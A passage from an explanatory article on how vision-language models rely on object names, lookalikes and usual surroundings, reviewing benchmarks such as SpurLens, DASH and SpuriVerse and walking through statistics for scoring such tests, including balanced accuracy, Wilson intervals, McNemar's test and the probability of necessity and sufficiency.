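| Dog breeds | 65.6% | 72.6% | 26.5% |
| Car models | 72.1% | 74.3% | 12.1% |
| Dishes of food | 78.7% | 85.4% | 65.0% |

Shorter descriptions that each covered one part did even worse, with an accuracy of 3.6% on birds. This is better than guessing among 200 species, but it means the model's accuracy had come almost entirely from the name. Baron and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which adding random words to the name helped about as much as adding a real description.

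CLIP often misidentifies the properties of even a single part. For each species, the researchers paired a correct statement, such as that the bird has red wings, with five incorrect ones. CLIP chose the correct statement 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. It scored 15% on the shape of "beaks" and 31% on the shape of "bills", although the two words mean the same thing. An early version of GPT-4 that accepts images averaged between 72% and 81% on colours, shapes and sizes, so not all VLMs share this weakness.

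These results are better evidence of how CLIP handles text than of what it detects in images. The vector for "cardinal" may match pictures of red birds with crests because CLIP learned from many such pictures, even if the vector for "a red bird with a crest" matches them poorly. So when the model fails to use a written description, that is weak evidence that it ignores the properties described.

### Descriptions that help without describing

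In *If CLIP Could Talk*, Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024) looked for the descriptions that work best by training a language model to describe classes of objects. They rewarded the model when the vector of its description was close to the vectors of that class's pictures, and penalized it when the text drifted too far from its normal output. The descriptions could include the object's name.

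The researchers did this for seven CLIP-type models on six sets of pictures. In 33 of the 42 combinations, the new descriptions gave higher accuracy than 80 standard captions. The researchers then used ChatGPT to sort the descriptions by whether they contained any information about the object and whether that information was visual.

| Captions | Accuracy on flowers |
| --- | --- |
| Standard captions | 63.3% |
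| New descriptions with no information about the flower | 72.2% |
| New descriptions of how the flower looks | 66.9% |
| New descriptions with only non-visual facts | 73.5% |

Uninformative descriptions, such as "Click to enlarge photo of" followed by the name, accounted for all or much of the improvement in 26 of the 33 cases. Informative descriptions improved accuracy on their own in 19 cases, and non-visual facts, such as that a bird lives in North America, contributed a lot in 15 of those. These counts are approximate because ChatGPT's sorting agreed with a manual check 86% to 88% of the time.

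Some of these phrases probably help because they resemble the captions a model was trained on. Adding "Click to enlarge" to a standard caption raised the accuracy of SigLIP, a later model of the same type as CLIP, from 77.2% to 78.2% on dog breeds, even though the phrase doesn't describe dogs. It did not help CLIP. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues found the text that best matches pictures of a kind, but text can match well because it describes a defining property, describes a common one, or reflects how people write captions.

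### Toys, statues and other lookalikes

A test for missed requirements needs objects that look like members of a kind but aren't. The only dedicated test seems to be in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* (Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld, 2025). It uses about 500 pictures of real things and 700 of lookalikes in 16 categories, including dogs, elephants, cars and houses. The lookalikes are toys, statues, drawings and chance resemblances, such as a pattern that looks like an animal.

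They tested only a small version of CLIP, which had to choose between two captions for each picture. The best pair they tried was "A photo of a real dog" and "An image of an object that looks like a dog", with the same wording for the other categories, and CLIP was right 81% of the time. When the first caption was just the word "dog", accuracy fell to 58%, the same score a model would get by calling every picture a lookalike.

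CLIP's image vectors contained more information about the distinction than these captions revealed. For each category, Cohen and colleagues subtracted the average vector of the real pictures from the average vector of the lookalikes. They averaged the results over 15 categories and used that direction to sort pictures in the sixteenth into real and lookalike. This was 88% accurate without captions and about 95% accurate when combined with a caption. They chose the settings that worked best, so these figures are probably a little high.

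The direction may have little to do with what makes something a dog, because drawings differ from photographs across the whole image, and statues and toys lack a real dog's fur. Cohen and colleagues varied the colours and materials to reduce such clues, but a model could still do well by detecting artwork and plastic. Such a model could fail on a lookalike with real fur, such as a taxidermied dog.

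A further problem is that people call a drawing of a dog a "dog" without mistaking it for an animal, and captions use the word in the same way. When the researchers searched a collection of web images for the bare names of the categories, human judges counted only 23% of CLIP's top five results as real examples. Adding "a photo of a real" raised this to 66%. A free naming question therefore can't show whether a model takes a lookalike for the real thing, so the tester has to ask whether the object is a dog or only looks like one.

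The choice of lookalikes also matters. *PVFH-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models mistake one object for another, has useful rules for choosing them. The object must clearly belong to one category, resemble a member of another at a glance, and not truthfully belong to both. A lemon-shaped bar of soap meets these conditions. A toy car might not, because many people would say it is a kind of car.

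For cups, a tester could photograph two objects from above in the same light, with the same glaze, outline and handle. One would be an ordinary cup and the other would be solid to the brim. The tester would ask what each object is, whether it is a cup or only looks like one, and whether it has a hollow. Suppose a model answers that the solid object has no hollow but is a real cup. It must have detected the difference, and since the two objects share every other cue, its answers would be good evidence that it doesn't treat a hollow as a requirement for being a cup.

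## Moving an object away from the things it usually appears with

A toaster is usually in a kitchen, often near a microwave, but a toaster on a lawn is still a toaster. Being near a microwave is therefore an incidental property of toasters, just as having a handle is an incidental property of cups. Unlike a handle, the microwave is part of the object's surroundings, so a tester can change only the surroundings and keep the toaster's parts and colour the same.

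One test shows the toaster without the things it usually appears with, and the other shows those things without the toaster. Both need ordinary pictures for comparison, which makes four cases. In each case, the tester asks the model whether a toaster is visible.

| Picture | Correct answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toaster beside a microwave | Yes | The model is bad at recognising toasters |
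| Toaster on a lawn | Yes | The model relies on the usual company to recognise a toaster |
| Microwave on a worktop, no toaster | No | The model takes the usual company as enough |
| Empty lawn | No | The model tends to answer "yes" whatever the picture shows |

A model can fail either test and pass the other. If it reports a toaster only when it detects both a toaster and a microwave, it will miss the toaster on the lawn. A model that reports a toaster whenever it detects either object will find that one, but it will also report a toaster on the worktop that has a microwave and no toaster.

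### Measuring which things appear together

To identify the things an object usually appears with, a tester needs to measure how much more often they appear together than they would by chance. Counting the images that show both is not enough, because some things appear with almost everything. Suppose that out of 1,000 images, 100 show a toaster, 50 a microwave and 500 a person. A toaster appears with a person in 50 images and with a microwave in 40. By chance, about 50 of the toaster images would show a person, but only about 5 would show a microwave.

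*Normalized pointwise mutual information* (NPMI) corrects for this. For two things a and b, where p is the share of images that show them,

NPMI(a, b) = ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))] / −ln p(a, b)

The numerator compares how often a and b appear together with how often they would by chance. Dividing by −ln p(a, b) keeps the result between −1, for things that never appear together, and 1, for things that always do. Zero means they appear together as often as they would by chance.

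If toasters and microwaves appeared independently, 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 of the images would show both. The actual share is 0.04, eight times as high, so the NPMI is ln 8 / −ln 0.04 = 2.08 / 3.22, or about 0.65. The NPMI for toasters and people is 0. If 200 images show a car and only two of those also show a toaster, the NPMI for toasters and cars is about −0.37.

NPMI is the same in both directions, unlike cue validity. In this example, 80% of the microwave images show a toaster, but only 40% of the toaster images show a microwave, so a microwave is a better sign of a toaster than the reverse. A tester may want to look at both percentages as well as the NPMI.

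### Objects in unusual company

Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, used NPMI to test five types of vision model. They started with COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. For each kind, they classed the 20% of its companions with the highest NPMI as typical and the 20% with the lowest as atypical. A photograph counted as typical for an object if it showed at least one typical companion and no atypical ones, and as atypical if it showed at least one atypical companion and no typical ones. This gave 465 typical and 389 atypical photographs.

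The models scored lower on the atypical photographs, with gaps ranging from 5.4 points for a large version of Co-DINO, an object detector, to 11.0 points for OpenCLIP, a CLIP-type model. Scores run from 0 to 100, but the scoring rules differ between types of model, so a 5-point gap for a detector may not mean the same as a 5-point gap for CLIP.

The typical and atypical scenes are different photographs rather than edited versions of the same one, so the atypical ones may be harder for other reasons, such as clutter or poor light. COCO's training photographs also lack some combinations altogether, such as a toaster with a giraffe. Gairola and colleagues therefore generated 5,523 scenes, each with a main object and up to five other objects that were either all typical or all atypical companions for it. One group of scenes used only combinations that never occur in COCO's training photographs.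 Other programs checked that each scene contained the requested objects and no distracting extras, and only 44.6% of the generated scenes were kept.

The table shows scores in typical and atypical scenes. With no companions, only the background differs.

| Model | No companions: typical / atypical | Four companions: typical / atypical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grounding DINO | 94.9 / 95.0 | 90.9 / 87.2 |
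| Co-DINO (small version) | 90.8 / 87.9 | 85.5 / 77.3 |
| DINOv3, trained further on COCO | 91.3 / 92.0 | 88.6 / 48.0 |

DINOv3, which was first trained on unlabelled images, had by far the largest gap in the table, at 40.6 points with four companions. LLaVA-OneVision, the only model in the study that generates written answers, had smaller gaps than most of the others, and they did not grow with the number of companions. This is mildly encouraging for models of its type, but it was also scored differently.

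Poor drawing by the image generator can't explain most of DINOv3's drop on strange scenes, because people could still clearly recognise the objects. Gairola and colleagues asked people to name everything they could identify in an earlier version of the scenes. People named the main object in 98.3% of the scenes without companion objects and 97.3% of those with combinations that never occur in COCO. On the same scenes, DINOv3's rate fell from 98.0% to 67.0%.

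Another possible problem is that COCO supplied both the photographs and the definition of which objects usually appear together. When Gairola and colleagues re-sorted the photographs using statistics from a different collection, the gaps shrank by 0.5 to 3.9 points, but none disappeared.

### More data, larger models and different training pictures

Training on more images did not reduce the gaps. On the synthetic scenes, the average gap was 10.8 points for CLIP and 14.7 for an OpenCLIP model of the same size trained on about five times as many image-caption pairs. Three successive versions of DINO, each with more training data than the last, had gaps of 19.3, 21.5 and 23.9 points. The DINO versions also differ in how they were trained, so the amount of data may not be the only cause. Still, the result is unsurprising, because a larger collection of ordinary photographs also shows toasters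 mostly in kitchens.

Larger models did better with the same data. The gap fell from 16.5 points for the smallest OpenCLIP model to 11.0 for the largest, and from 28.1 to 19.8 for DINOv3.

Gairola and colleagues also tried changing which objects appear together during training. An existing method pastes cut-out objects into training photographs at random. Their version chooses each object with probability proportional to exp(3.5 × (1 − NPMI) / 2), which favours objects that rarely appear with the main one. With the invented counts, it would paste a giraffe (NPMI −1) into a toaster picture about 18 times as often as a microwave (NPMI 0.65). Late in training, they also added some generated scenes with unusual combinations of objects, then averaged the resulting model with the earlier one.

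| Gap between typical and atypical | Before | Random pasting | Favouring unusual company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Co-DINO, photographs | 9.2 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Grounding DINO, photographs | 6.3 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| DINOv3, photographs | 5.5 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Co-DINO, synthetic scenes | 6.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Grounding DINO, synthetic scenes | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| DINOv3, synthetic scenes | 22.2 | −0.7 | −0.8 |

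The remedy nearly closed the gaps on synthetic scenes, but on photographs it narrowed them by 1.6 points at most. Random pasting alone produced most of the improvement. Perhaps the gaps on photographs are partly due to other difficulties, which changing the objects that appear together cannot fix.

Removing companion objects from the training photographs worked less well than adding unusual ones. It reduced DINOv3's gap on synthetic scenes only from 20.0 to 18.2 points, and its gap on photographs grew slightly. Training on pictures of a toaster alone does not expose a model to a toaster beside an unusual companion, such as a giraffe. Gairola and colleagues did not test their remedy on CLIP-type models or on models that write answers, both of which learn associations between objects from huge web collections.

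### Asking people what a classifier relies on

NPMI only covers things that somebody has labelled. An older approach is to take the patterns a classifier uses and ask people where those patterns are in the picture. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) did this with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

Singla and Feizi's classifier represents a picture as 2,048 numbers, called features, just before it chooses a class. Each feature rises when a certain visual pattern is present. For each class, they multiplied each feature's average value by its weight in the decision and kept the five features with the largest products. For example, a feature with an average of 2 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6, more than the 0.4 from a feature with an average of 0.5 and a weight of 0.8.

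Crowd workers then looked at the five images in which a feature was strongest, with the relevant area highlighted, and decided whether that area was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each feature, and the majority answer set its label. Of 1,160 features across 232 classes, the workers placed 160 outside the main object, such as the fingers in pictures of sticking plasters. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the labelling to all 1,000 classes and found 630 such features out of 5,000. In 15 classes, all five features were outside the main object.

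Singla and Feizi also added noise to parts of the pictures to see which parts classifiers relied on. For drakes, noise on any of the accompanying features reduced one standard classifier's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any feature of the bird itself reduced it by less than 5%.

They call the features on the object "core" and say these are always part of the object's definition. But the workers only judged whether a pattern was on the main object. A cup's handle would count as "core" by that test, so a "core" feature may be defining or incidental. The labels separate an object from its surroundings, which is enough to test the use of context but not to decide which features a cup must have.

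### Running both tests on models that answer questions

This method found no accompanying features for nearly two-thirds of ImageNet's classes. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automated the search to find more of these features. For each object, GPT-4 suggested 32 things that often appear with it, and a filter removed any that were parts of the object. The object detector OWLv2 then ranked photographs by how clearly they showed each remaining item.

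The researchers took the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking and asked the model three versions of a yes-or-no question about whether the object was visible. They did this separately for photographs with and without the object. For each object, they reported the companion that made the largest difference.

The table shows how often the models reported an object in COCO photographs. Four of the models date from 2024 or earlier, and Qwen3.5 is from February 2026.

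| Model | Object with companion | Object alone | Companion alone | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

"Alone" here means without that particular companion. All five models missed more objects when the companion was absent and falsely reported more objects when it was present. Qwen3.5 did better than Qwen2-VL on these photographs but worse on ImageNet, where its rate of false reports with the companion present was 18.8%, compared with 12.1% for Qwen2-VL. Hosseini and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these results because the most influential companion can differ between models.

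Reporting only the largest difference also exaggerates the effect. Suppose a model recognises an object 90% of the time whatever surrounds it, and gives the same answer to all three versions of the question. Between two sets of 100 photographs, chance alone would produce differences with a standard deviation of about 4 points. The largest of 20 independent differences would average about 8 points, even though no companion had any effect. Hosseini and colleagues concluded that their effects were statistically significant compared with a random baseline, but the gaps in recognition they reported are probably too large. Chance affects the false reports less, because the rate of false reports varies little between samples when a model rarely reports absent objects.

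The false reports on COCO have a different weakness. COCO's labels miss some objects, and a street photograph is more likely than a random one to contain an unlabelled hydrant. A model that correctly reported the hydrant would be counted as wrong. Hosseini and colleagues excluded three kinds of object for this reason, but the remaining kinds probably include some unlabelled objects too.

They also tried five changes to the prompt, such as asking for a description first or listing the companion objects that might mislead the model. None reliably removed the effect. Listing the companions cut Llama-3.2's false reports when a companion was present from 11.0% to 4.8%, but it also cut the model's recognition of objects shown with their usual companions from 95.1% to 73.3%. The model seems to have become less likely to answer "yes" without getting better at separating objects from their surroundings.

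### Searching the web for false reports

In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched billions of web images for pictures in which a model reports an object that isn't there. The search covered 380 kinds of object and three models.

For each object, the researchers had a language model write 50 descriptions of scenes that might mislead a multimodal model about it. One method used these descriptions to search for real images. The other generated images from the descriptions, adjusted them until the model reported the object and a detector did not, and then searched for similar real images. In both cases, the researchers kept the real images that produced this disagreement between the model and the detector. They then looked for more images like these to check that the error was systematic, and grouped the results.

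The search found more than 950,000 images in over 19,000 groups. Many of the errors came from things that usually appear with the missing object. For example, PaliGemma reported a cello in pictures of sheet music and a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, on bare mountainsides. Other errors are harder to explain, such as a leopard in pictures of beads. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned about "leopard beads", which have a leopard-skin pattern, although the beads in these pictures were of a different type. If so, the error would come from the word "leopard" in the beads' name rather than from the animal's usual surroundings.

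When people checked a sample of PaliGemma's images, they found the object in 5.2% and were unsure about another 7.8%. They also checked 137 apparent false reports from an older test based on COCO's labels, and 25.5% of those pictures did contain the object. This supports the concern about COCO's labels in the SpurLens results.

These totals don't show how often models make these errors on ordinary pictures, because the search was designed to find them. The results on other models are more informative. On average, the images misled a model from the Prismatic family 60% of the time, but Llama 3.2 only 11%. Two sizes of Qwen2-VL, with 7 and 72 billion parameters in their language models, were misled 19% and 18% of the time, so a larger language model hardly helped.

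Augustin and colleagues also built a smaller test from images in which both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2 had reported an object that people confirmed was absent. Of the four additional models in their main comparison, GPT-4o-mini did best, correctly answering "no" for 76.7% of these images, and PaliGemma 2 did worst, with 40.9%, though both models are now old.

Training PaliGemma on some of the misleading images, mixed with pictures that did contain the objects, raised its accuracy on this test from 56.4% to 68.0%. Its accuracy fell only slightly elsewhere, by 0.8 points on the older COCO-based test and 0.9 points on general questions about images. The experiment was small, however, and nearly a third of the model's answers on the new test were still wrong.

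### Questions with a tempting wrong answer

Surroundings can also mislead a model about what is happening in a picture. It may answer that the weather is rainy because a person has an umbrella, even if the sun is shining. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected errors of this kind from GPT-4o's answers to 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images.

GPT-4o got 11,225 of the questions wrong. When asked about those errors, it attributed 1,717 to a misleading association, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For each of these cases, Yang and colleagues generated ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the question if the feature reduced the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. The final set has 124 questions, each with its original picture and ten generated pictures that contain the misleading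 feature.

Fifteen models, the newest from 2025, answered between 15.3% and 37.9% of the original questions correctly, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. They scored between 64.0% and 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources. GPT-4o's 15.3% was bound to be low because the questions came from its own errors, and other models may share many of its weaknesses. The generated pictures are a somewhat fairer test. The best model on them, o4-mini, scored 51.5%, although the selection still favoured questions that misled at least one of the three models used for checking.

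Only about a third of the 124 questions involve objects that usually appear together. Others involve a scarf that looks like a stuffed toy, or a figure so prominent that the model ignores the person the question is about. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model relies too much on which objects usually appear together.

Warning GPT-4o about misleading features raised its accuracy on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary ones by about 2 points. Further training had larger effects in both directions. After training on the generated pictures, Llama-3.2-11B's accuracy on misleading questions it had not seen rose from 41.6% to 80.0%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.4% to 56.8%. Yang and colleagues suggest that models rely on such shortcuts for some of their normal performance. The model may also have learned to avoid the most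 obvious answer, which was usually wrong in its new training material but is usually right elsewhere. Adding ordinary questions to the training reduced the loss, but the model still scored only 64.7% on them.

An earlier benchmark, *MM-SpuBench* (2024), has 2,400 multiple-choice questions covering nine sources of error, including background, accompanying objects, colour and lighting. Its builders chose pictures for which CLIP ranked the right class too low, but left out those ranked so low that the label was probably wrong or the object hard to see. GPT-4V then identified the features that might have misled CLIP. In one example, a person holds a boot upright over a bathroom sink, near a bottle of mouthwash, and a model describes the boot as a container for liquids.

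In the benchmark's tests, 15 models that were current in 2024 still relied on misleading features. But the selection of pictures favours ones that are difficult for CLIP, which many models of that period used as their image encoder. Yang and colleagues describe the benchmark as having models choose the feature that best identifies an object. They object that a model might choose a poor feature in its answer but use a better one to recognise the object.

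### When surroundings are good evidence

People also use surroundings to identify objects, usually with good reason. A blurred white box on a kitchen worktop is more likely to be a toaster than a beehive. A model that ignored the kitchen would lose useful information.

*Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2026) examines the opposite inference, from object to scene. The researchers cut objects out of photographs, placed them on a grey background and asked two models which of eight scenes each object came from. LLaVA-1.5 was right 58.6% of the time and InternVL3.5 53.4%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. If any scene in which the object sometimes appears counts as correct, both models scored about 85%.

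The models were more likely to succeed when the object appeared in more pictures of the scene and when it more strongly indicated that scene. These two properties correspond to prevalence and cue validity, which earlier research found affect people's judgements similarly. The models therefore seem to have learned real regularities about where things are found, and similar knowledge could help them recognise an object from its scene.

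Whether the scene helps depends on the model. InternVL3.5 named 91% of the objects correctly in the full photograph and 76% on the grey background. LLaVA-1.5 did better on the grey background, at 71% compared with 62% in the full photograph. InternVL3.5's gain from the scene may come partly from the multiple-choice format, because each of the seven wrong options was an object typical of a different scene. A model that recognised a kitchen could rule out most of them from the scene alone.

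The more clearly an object is visible, the less weight a model should give its surroundings. Suppose a metal box stands by a country road, where mailboxes are 50 times as common as toasters. In a blurred photograph, the box's appearance might favour "toaster" by only 5 to 1, which leaves odds of 10 to 1 that it is a mailbox. "Mailbox" is then a sensible answer, even if it is wrong. In a sharp photograph that shows two slots and a lever, the appearance might favour "toaster" by 5,000 to 1. The odds are then 100 to 1 that it is a toaster, and a model that still answers "mailbox" has given the road too much weight.

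Image classifiers rely more on the background when the object is small. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) found this in *Corner Cases* by pasting objects onto different backgrounds. When the object's frame filled a quarter of the picture, a standard classifier was right 65.9% of the time on the object's own background and 46.6% on a random one. When the frame filled a sixteenth, accuracy was 38.6% and 8.7%. Relying more on the background is reasonable when the object is hard to see, but the 19-point drop for larger objects suggests that the classifier also relied on it when the object was easier to see.

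Showing a picture to people can establish whether it contains enough evidence to identify the object. In Gairola and colleagues' strangest scenes, people still named 97.3% of the main objects, so the unusual surroundings did not justify DINOv3's errors. As with the red kumquat, though, the errors could come from using an object's usual surroundings as a cue to its identity rather than as a requirement, and none of these studies included a question about whether a toaster could stand on a lawn.

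When a model reports an object that isn't in the picture, its answer is easier to judge, because the question is about what is visible. If a model is asked whether a fire hydrant is visible and the picture clearly doesn't contain one, "yes" is wrong, even though an ordinary street may be good evidence that there is a hydrant nearby.

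## Scoring the tests and ruling out other explanations

A tester learns the most by asking the presence, naming and necessity questions about the same object. The table applies to a model that has already named the ordinary cup correctly and found its handle and hollow. For the solid block, the naming question lets the model answer that the object only looks like a cup.

| Picture | Is the handle or hollow visible? | What is it? | Could a cup lack one? | Most likely reading |
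| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cup, handle removed | No | A cup | Yes | No error |
| Cup, handle removed | No | A bowl | No | False requirement |
| Cup, handle removed | No | A bowl | Yes | Handle used as a strong cue, or stated rule not applied |
| Cup, handle removed | No | A cup | No | False requirement in words only |
| Cup, handle removed | Yes | A cup | Yes | Poor perception |
| Solid block | No | A cup | Yes | Missed requirement |
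| Solid block | No | A cup | No | Stated rule not applied |
| Solid block | Yes | A cup | No | Poor perception |

Suppose a model answers that a cup can lack a handle, but labels the picture of the handleless cup "a bowl". The tester can replace the picture with a description, such as "a small china vessel for drinking tea, with no handle", and ask for the name again. If the model answers "a cup", something in the picture led it to the wrong name. If it still answers "a bowl", it isn't applying its own rule even when the object is described in words.

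### Benchmarks that combine several questions

Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *See, Think, Use*, sort errors in a similar way. They ask the model to draw a box around every instance of the thing in question, and they repeat the original question with a written description in place of the image. They count a wrong answer about the image as a failure to see if the boxes are also wrong. If the boxes are right and the model answers correctly from the description, they conclude that it saw the evidence but didn't use it.

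They tried this on 332 counting questions from Vo and colleagues' altered pictures, such as animals with an extra leg. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B each answered fewer than 8% correctly, but apparently for different reasons. For Qwen, 69.3% of all answers were failures to see and 26.5% were seeing without using. For InternVL, the figures were 88.6% and 3.6%.

InternVL may detect more than this suggests, because it is bad at drawing boxes. On a test about small objects, only 0.5% of its boxes were right, yet it answered 52.9% of the questions correctly with the image and 35.1% without it. Asking whether an object is present avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to draw a box.

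*VLind-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, presents its questions in sequence and drops an item once the model fails a step. One picture, for example, shows the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. The first steps test whether the model knows what the statue normally holds, recognises the statue, and accepts a written statement about the sword. The model's answer about the sword in the picture counts only if it passes all three.

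Scoring models only on items where they passed the earlier steps can change their ranking. LLaVA-1.5 13B and InstructBLIP 7B, both now very old, were each right about the altered pictures for roughly 21% of all items. On the items where they had passed the earlier steps, LLaVA was right 42.0% of the time and InstructBLIP 14.6%. But each model is then scored on its own set of remaining items, and a weak model may be left with only the easiest. A tester who scores this way should also report how many items remain for each model.

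No published benchmark appears to include presence, naming and necessity questions about the same matched items. The closest is probably *VISaGE* (Frank and Allaway, 2025), which has 1,601 photographs of exceptions, such as lionesses and three-legged cats, and the same number of typical photographs. Frank and Allaway asked 11 models about the individual ("Does this lion have a mane?") and about the kind ("Do lions have manes?"). The benchmark has no naming question, and its question about the kind doesn't test necessity, since a general statement like "ducks lay eggs" can be true even though male ducks don't lay them.

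The models answered questions about a kind less accurately when the picture showed an exception. A picture of a lioness evidently affected their answers about whether lions have manes, though it should not have. A tester should therefore ask the necessity question in a separate conversation, without a picture. Otherwise, a model may accept that cups can lack handles only because it has just seen one without a handle.

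### A worked score

The counts in this example are invented. A tester has 100 photographs of cups with handles and makes two edited copies of each. One copy has the handle removed, and the other keeps the handle but has an equal area edited elsewhere. The tester also has 100 pictures of solid, cup-shaped blocks, one matching each cup.

| Picture | Model answers "cup" | People answer "cup" |
| --- | --- | --- |
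| Original cup | 98 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Equal area elsewhere edited | 96 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Handle removed | 70 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Solid block | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

The model recognizes 28 fewer cups when the handle is removed and 2 fewer when an edit is made elsewhere, so the handle accounts for 26 of the lost cups, or 26 percentage points. People also say that five of the cups without handles aren't cups, perhaps because they now look like tumblers, and the model shouldn't lose marks for agreeing with them. Excluding those five would still leave at least 21 of the 26.

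This shows that the handle affects the name the model gives. The tester still needs the model's answers to the presence and necessity questions to tell whether the model wrongly treats the handle as required or only uses it as a strong cue.

The model calls 90 of the blocks cups, 80 more than people do. Before concluding that the model doesn't require a cup to be hollow, the tester needs to check whether it reports a hollow in those pictures. If it reports one in 85 of the 90, it has mostly misread the pictures. If it describes the blocks as solid but still calls them cups, the error is about what a cup is.

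*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the accuracies on the two tests. The model is right about 70% of the cups without handles and 10% of the solid blocks, so its balanced accuracy is 40%. People score 92.5%. A model that called everything a cup would get 100% on the cups and 0% on the blocks, for a balanced accuracy of 50%. The tested model does worse than that because it labels 90% of the blocks as cups, but only 70% of the real cups without handles.

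Ordinary accuracy can hide this. In a test with 900 cups without handles and 100 blocks, a model that called everything a cup would score 90%. Luo and colleagues also report balanced accuracy for their edited pairs, and GPT-6.1 Sol's nearly perfect score on the originals falls to 73.3% when the edited images have equal weight. The average should always appear with its two parts, because a model that was right about 10% of the cups and 70% of the blocks would also average 40% but mainly make the opposite error.

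### How much could be chance

With only 100 cups, the model's 70% is an estimate of how it would do on cups of this sort in general. A 95% *confidence interval* gives a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The simplest formula works badly near 0% or 100%. For 98 correct answers out of 100, it gives an upper limit of 100.7%. Luo and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which avoids this:

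[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of items and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 70 out of 100, the interval runs from 60.4% to 78.1%. For the cups edited elsewhere, with 96 out of 100, it runs from 90.2% to 98.4%.

Comparing these two intervals ignores that both sets of pictures show the same cups. A cup that is hard to name in one version is likely to be hard in the other, so comparing the versions cup by cup removes the variation in difficulty between cups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a paired comparison can be several times more powerful than a comparison of averages.

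McNemar's test does this for yes-or-no outcomes. It needs the counts for each combination of answers, which might look like this:

| | Handle removed: "cup" | Handle removed: another name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edited elsewhere: "cup" | 69 | 27 |
| Edited elsewhere: another name | 1 | 3 |

The 72 cups with the same result in both versions don't help to decide which edit does more harm. Of the other 28, the model lost the name "cup" 27 times when the handle went and once when the other edit was made. If the two edits were equally harmful, each of these 28 cups would be as likely to fall on one side as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 27 to 1, in either direction, is

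2 × (1 + 28) / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.0000002,

or about one in 4.6 million. An approximate 95% interval for the 26-point difference runs from 17 to 35 points, which is more useful than the probability because it also shows how large the effect might be.

Luo and colleagues used this test to compare two runs of the same question. GLM 5.3 FlashX changed its answer about whether the part was visible on 101 edited images, but 50 changes went one way and 51 the other, so its overall rate showed no sign of a shift. Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed only 31 answers, but they split 22 to 9, and a split at least that uneven has a 0.029 probability of arising by chance. That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but they tested nine models. With nine independent tests, the chance that at least one falls below the threshold when nothing has changed can be as high as 37%.

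All these calculations treat the items as independent, and often they aren't. Luo and colleagues made up to ten pairs from a single photograph. If a photograph is badly lit, every pair made from it will be harder.

Suppose the 100 cups come from 25 photographs of four cups each, and the effects of removing the handle correlate at 0.5 within a photograph. The variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5 = 2.5. The 100 cups therefore provide as much information as 40 independent ones, and the interval for the difference widens to roughly 12 to 40 points. This interval still excludes zero, but the interval for a smaller effect might not. *evalci* (2026) reports that when an evaluation samples the same item repeatedly, the correct standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones.

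A tester can allow for this by resampling whole photographs. A program draws 25 photographs at random from the original 25, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference using every cup in the photographs drawn. It does this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Ding and colleagues resampled 2,000 times, keeping related images together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas that account for both pairing and grouping without resampling.

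### The probability of necessity and sufficiency

The handle's effect on the name can also be expressed as a *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS), a measure from the theory of causation. For a randomly chosen cup, it is the probability that the model would answer "cup" if the handle were there and would give another answer if it weren't:

PNS = P(A₁ = "cup" and A₀ ≠ "cup")

A₁ is the model's answer with the handle, and A₀ is its answer without it. The handle is necessary in that the model stops answering "cup" without it, and sufficient in that restoring it brings the answer back.

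Usually nobody can observe both answers for the same object. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Seeking the Necessary and Sufficient Causal Features in Multimodal Representation Learning*, who use PNS for training models, set out two conditions that make it possible to estimate from rates. *Monotonicity* requires that adding a handle never changes the answer from "cup" to something else. The PNS is then the difference between two rates:

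PNS = P(A₁ = "cup") − P(A₀ = "cup")

To get these rates from ordinary photographs, the tester also needs *exogeneity*, which here means that cups with and without handles don't differ in other ways that affect the answer. They are unlikely to meet this condition in ordinary photographs. For instance, many cups without handles are made of paper, and a model might name those differently because of the material.

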